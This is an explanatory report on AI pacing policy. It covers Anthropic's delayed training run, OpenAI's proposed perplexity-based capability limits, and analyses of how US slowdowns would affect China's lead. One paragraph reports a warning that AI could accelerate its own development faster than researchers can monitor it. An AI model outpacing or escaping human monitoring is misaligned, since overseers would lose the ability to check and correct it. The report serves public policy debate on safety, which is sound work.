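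Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the six-week delay, because outsiders never saw the original date and won't see training begin. Anthropic had told investors in October that it had put off a pre-training run for more than a month to protect the model from theft. The blogger accepts that the delay probably happened, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic kept selling new models, including Opus 5.5 in September and two more in early November. The rise in its share price on 30 November is weak evidence about caution, since the stock joined a set of global indexes that day and index funds had to buy it.

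NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI's intelligence may exceed people's. The limits would rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor what its models do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested common limits eight days earlier. He warned that as soon as 2027, AI could speed up its own development faster than researchers learn to monitor it (do Rosario (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*).

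The limits would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If a model typically gives the word that actually comes next a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. More exactly,

perplexity = 1 / (geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the actual words).

A better model has a lower perplexity, so the limit would be a floor that developers agree not to go below.

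According to Diario TI, Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The second weakness is serious because Epoch AI links the faster progress since 2024 to reasoning models. If the industry had adopted a perplexity limit in 2023, it could have missed much of that acceleration. OpenAI wants to use other tests as well, and Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure.

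OpenAI would rely on an agreement between developers, whereas Amodei wants a law. OpenAI hasn't said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rule. But it reasonably complains that its September pause had a "real competitive cost", and that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

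OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), published six months after ChatGPT, suggested that developers could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year, with an international agency to back them. By late 2026 there was still no such agreement, but two leading developers had paused their own training, which none had done in 2023.

### What would Chinese developers do?

Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows, or Chinese projects would pull ahead. His argument assumes that Chinese developers would keep up their present speed. An analysis in ChinaTalk disputes this on the grounds that much of their speed comes from following American companies.

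The analyst calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save effort by riding close behind the leader. Chinese developers draft by training on American models' answers, adopting methods that Americans have already proved, stealing secrets, and buying specialised training data months later at a much lower price. Two scenarios are based on the estimate that Chinese models would be 13 or 14 months behind without this help, rather than about seven.

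In one scenario, the United States limits its developers' computing power or how far they may automate their research. If each doubling of computing power is worth a little over three months, even a large cut sets them back only a limited amount of time. The table applies that rate to cuts of different sizes. One column assumes that drafting always recovers six and a half months for Chinese developers, as it is thought to do now. The other assumes that it always recovers half of the lead, because followers have less to learn when the leader is closer.

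| Share of US computing power given up | Remaining advantage | Lead without drafting | Lead if drafting recovers 6.5 months | Lead if drafting recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| A quarter | 12 times | 11.7 months | 5.2 months | 5.8 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.8 months | 3.3 months | 4.9 months |
| Three quarters | 4 times | 6.5 months | None | 3.3 months |

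These rough calculations rely on an estimate based on scarce evidence. They support ChinaTalk's conclusion that moderate limits would shrink the American lead without eliminating it, but they also show that a very deep cut could erase it. All the rows assume China's chip supply stays the same. If Chinese companies smuggled in more chips or rented more abroad, the American advantage would shrink even without a slowdown.

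In the other scenario, American developers keep training but delay each release by six more months for safety tests. Chinese developers would have nothing newer to copy during those months. ChinaTalk expects the real American lead, now about nine months counting unreleased models, to hold or even grow. If Chinese developers could learn nothing from new American models, they would eventually fall 13 or 14 months behind.

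To the public, though, China would seem to be catching up. American companies' public models would be about eight months behind their best internal ones, so a Chinese model nine months behind the real frontier would trail the public American models by only one month, and one 13 and a half months behind would trail them by five and a half. Today that gap is seven months. Release delays could therefore increase Americans' fear of losing even if the real lead stayed the same or widened. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against slowing down unless someone addresses that fear.

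Delays would not stop every kind of drafting. Researchers would still exchange ideas, and spies could steal a model that no customer has seen. American companies have also begun to hide their models' detailed reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this and other defences cut the data copiers collect by 90–99%, though it expects copiers to find workarounds. In programming, copiers can manage without the reasoning, because they can see the code a model writes and test whether it works. In ChinaTalk's view, programming is also where China has drafted most.

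China's strategy is another reason to doubt that it would overtake the United States. In November 2025, Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that China had accepted staying a year or two behind in models while it spent about ten years building up its chip industry, and that it would meanwhile try to win by using AI in factories, drones and robots. In that case, he thought, American safety rules would change the outcome so little that he wasn't sure whether they would help or hurt. Alexander estimated that a tenfold computing advantage gives a lead of one to two years. At ChinaTalk's rate the lead would be about 11 months, so his estimate implies a longer American lead.

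In testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan also described the Chinese government as more interested in using AI than in reaching AGI. An American slowdown could change those priorities if it convinced Beijing that the frontier was within reach. The analyses cover how Chinese developers have behaved while following a fast leader, and nobody has seen what they would do if the leader slowed down.

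### The Chinese reading of pacing

Chinese state media reacted with hostility to Amodei's September essay. China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. In Global Times' *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, telecoms analyst Ma Jihua said that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down, and predicted, "No company will actually slow down."

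The critics have a point about Amodei's motives, because he openly wants to contain China. He wants tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on copying, and he has written that democracies' lead should be as large as possible so they have room to pace themselves. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the plan is for China to stay behind while America decides how fast to go.

Ma's prediction has held up less well. Anthropic postponed a training run and OpenAI paused one, each without waiting for its rivals to do the same. But the evidence comes from the companies themselves, and neither delay is known to have lasted more than a few months.

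The critics also said that American companies were nervous because the gap had narrowed, and Global Times cited a Stanford figure of only 2.7% for the gap between the two countries' best models. A small difference in test scores can still represent many months of work. Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have been four to 14 months behind.

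On the Trivium China Podcast, the analyst Kendra Schaefer says China takes the risks of AI seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. She thinks a major security incident could persuade Beijing to restrict the release of models that anyone can download. But she expects Beijing to close itself off rather than share what happened, based on how it handled COVID-19. Such restrictions would limit dangerous releases without giving other countries any reason to trust China.

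### When holding back can work

Holding a model back delays a race only until the first rival launches a similar product, so the delay tends to be shorter when there are more rivals. Suppose each of *n* rivals is equally likely to launch at any time in the next twelve months, independently of the others. The average delay is then 12 / (*n* + 1) months. That is six months with one rival, four with two (the number at today's strict frontier), and less than two with six.

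Companies time their launches partly in response to rivals, and a rumour can be enough to bring a launch forward. Anthropic had few serious competitors in 2022, but on Hao's account one of them learned about Claude and hurried its own launch. Leaks are more likely in 2026, since thousands of people work at the leading companies and dozens have talked to journalists about unreleased models. A developer that intends to hold a model back may now do better to announce this and let evaluators confirm it than to rely on secrecy.

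A shared rule would remove much of the disadvantage that Amodei and Altman complain about. If every frontier developer had to wait 60 days, none would lose its place by waiting, and customers could not switch to a competitor that had not waited. A rule in one country would still exempt developers elsewhere. ChinaTalk's figures suggest that the United States could accept that exemption for a moderate slowdown, and the argument that it must first reach an agreement with China looks weaker than many American politicians assume.

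A rule on holding models back would also have to cover training. Delaying releases gives banks time to repair their software, but companies can still use the unreleased models to develop better ones. Fudenberg and Koh's model also supports covering training, since rivals in it slow down together only when each can see the other's internal progress soon enough to respond. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and its next pre-training run is due to start no earlier than January 2027. Whether those evaluators can publicly confirm the start date will be an early test of whether outsiders can verify that a company has slowed down.
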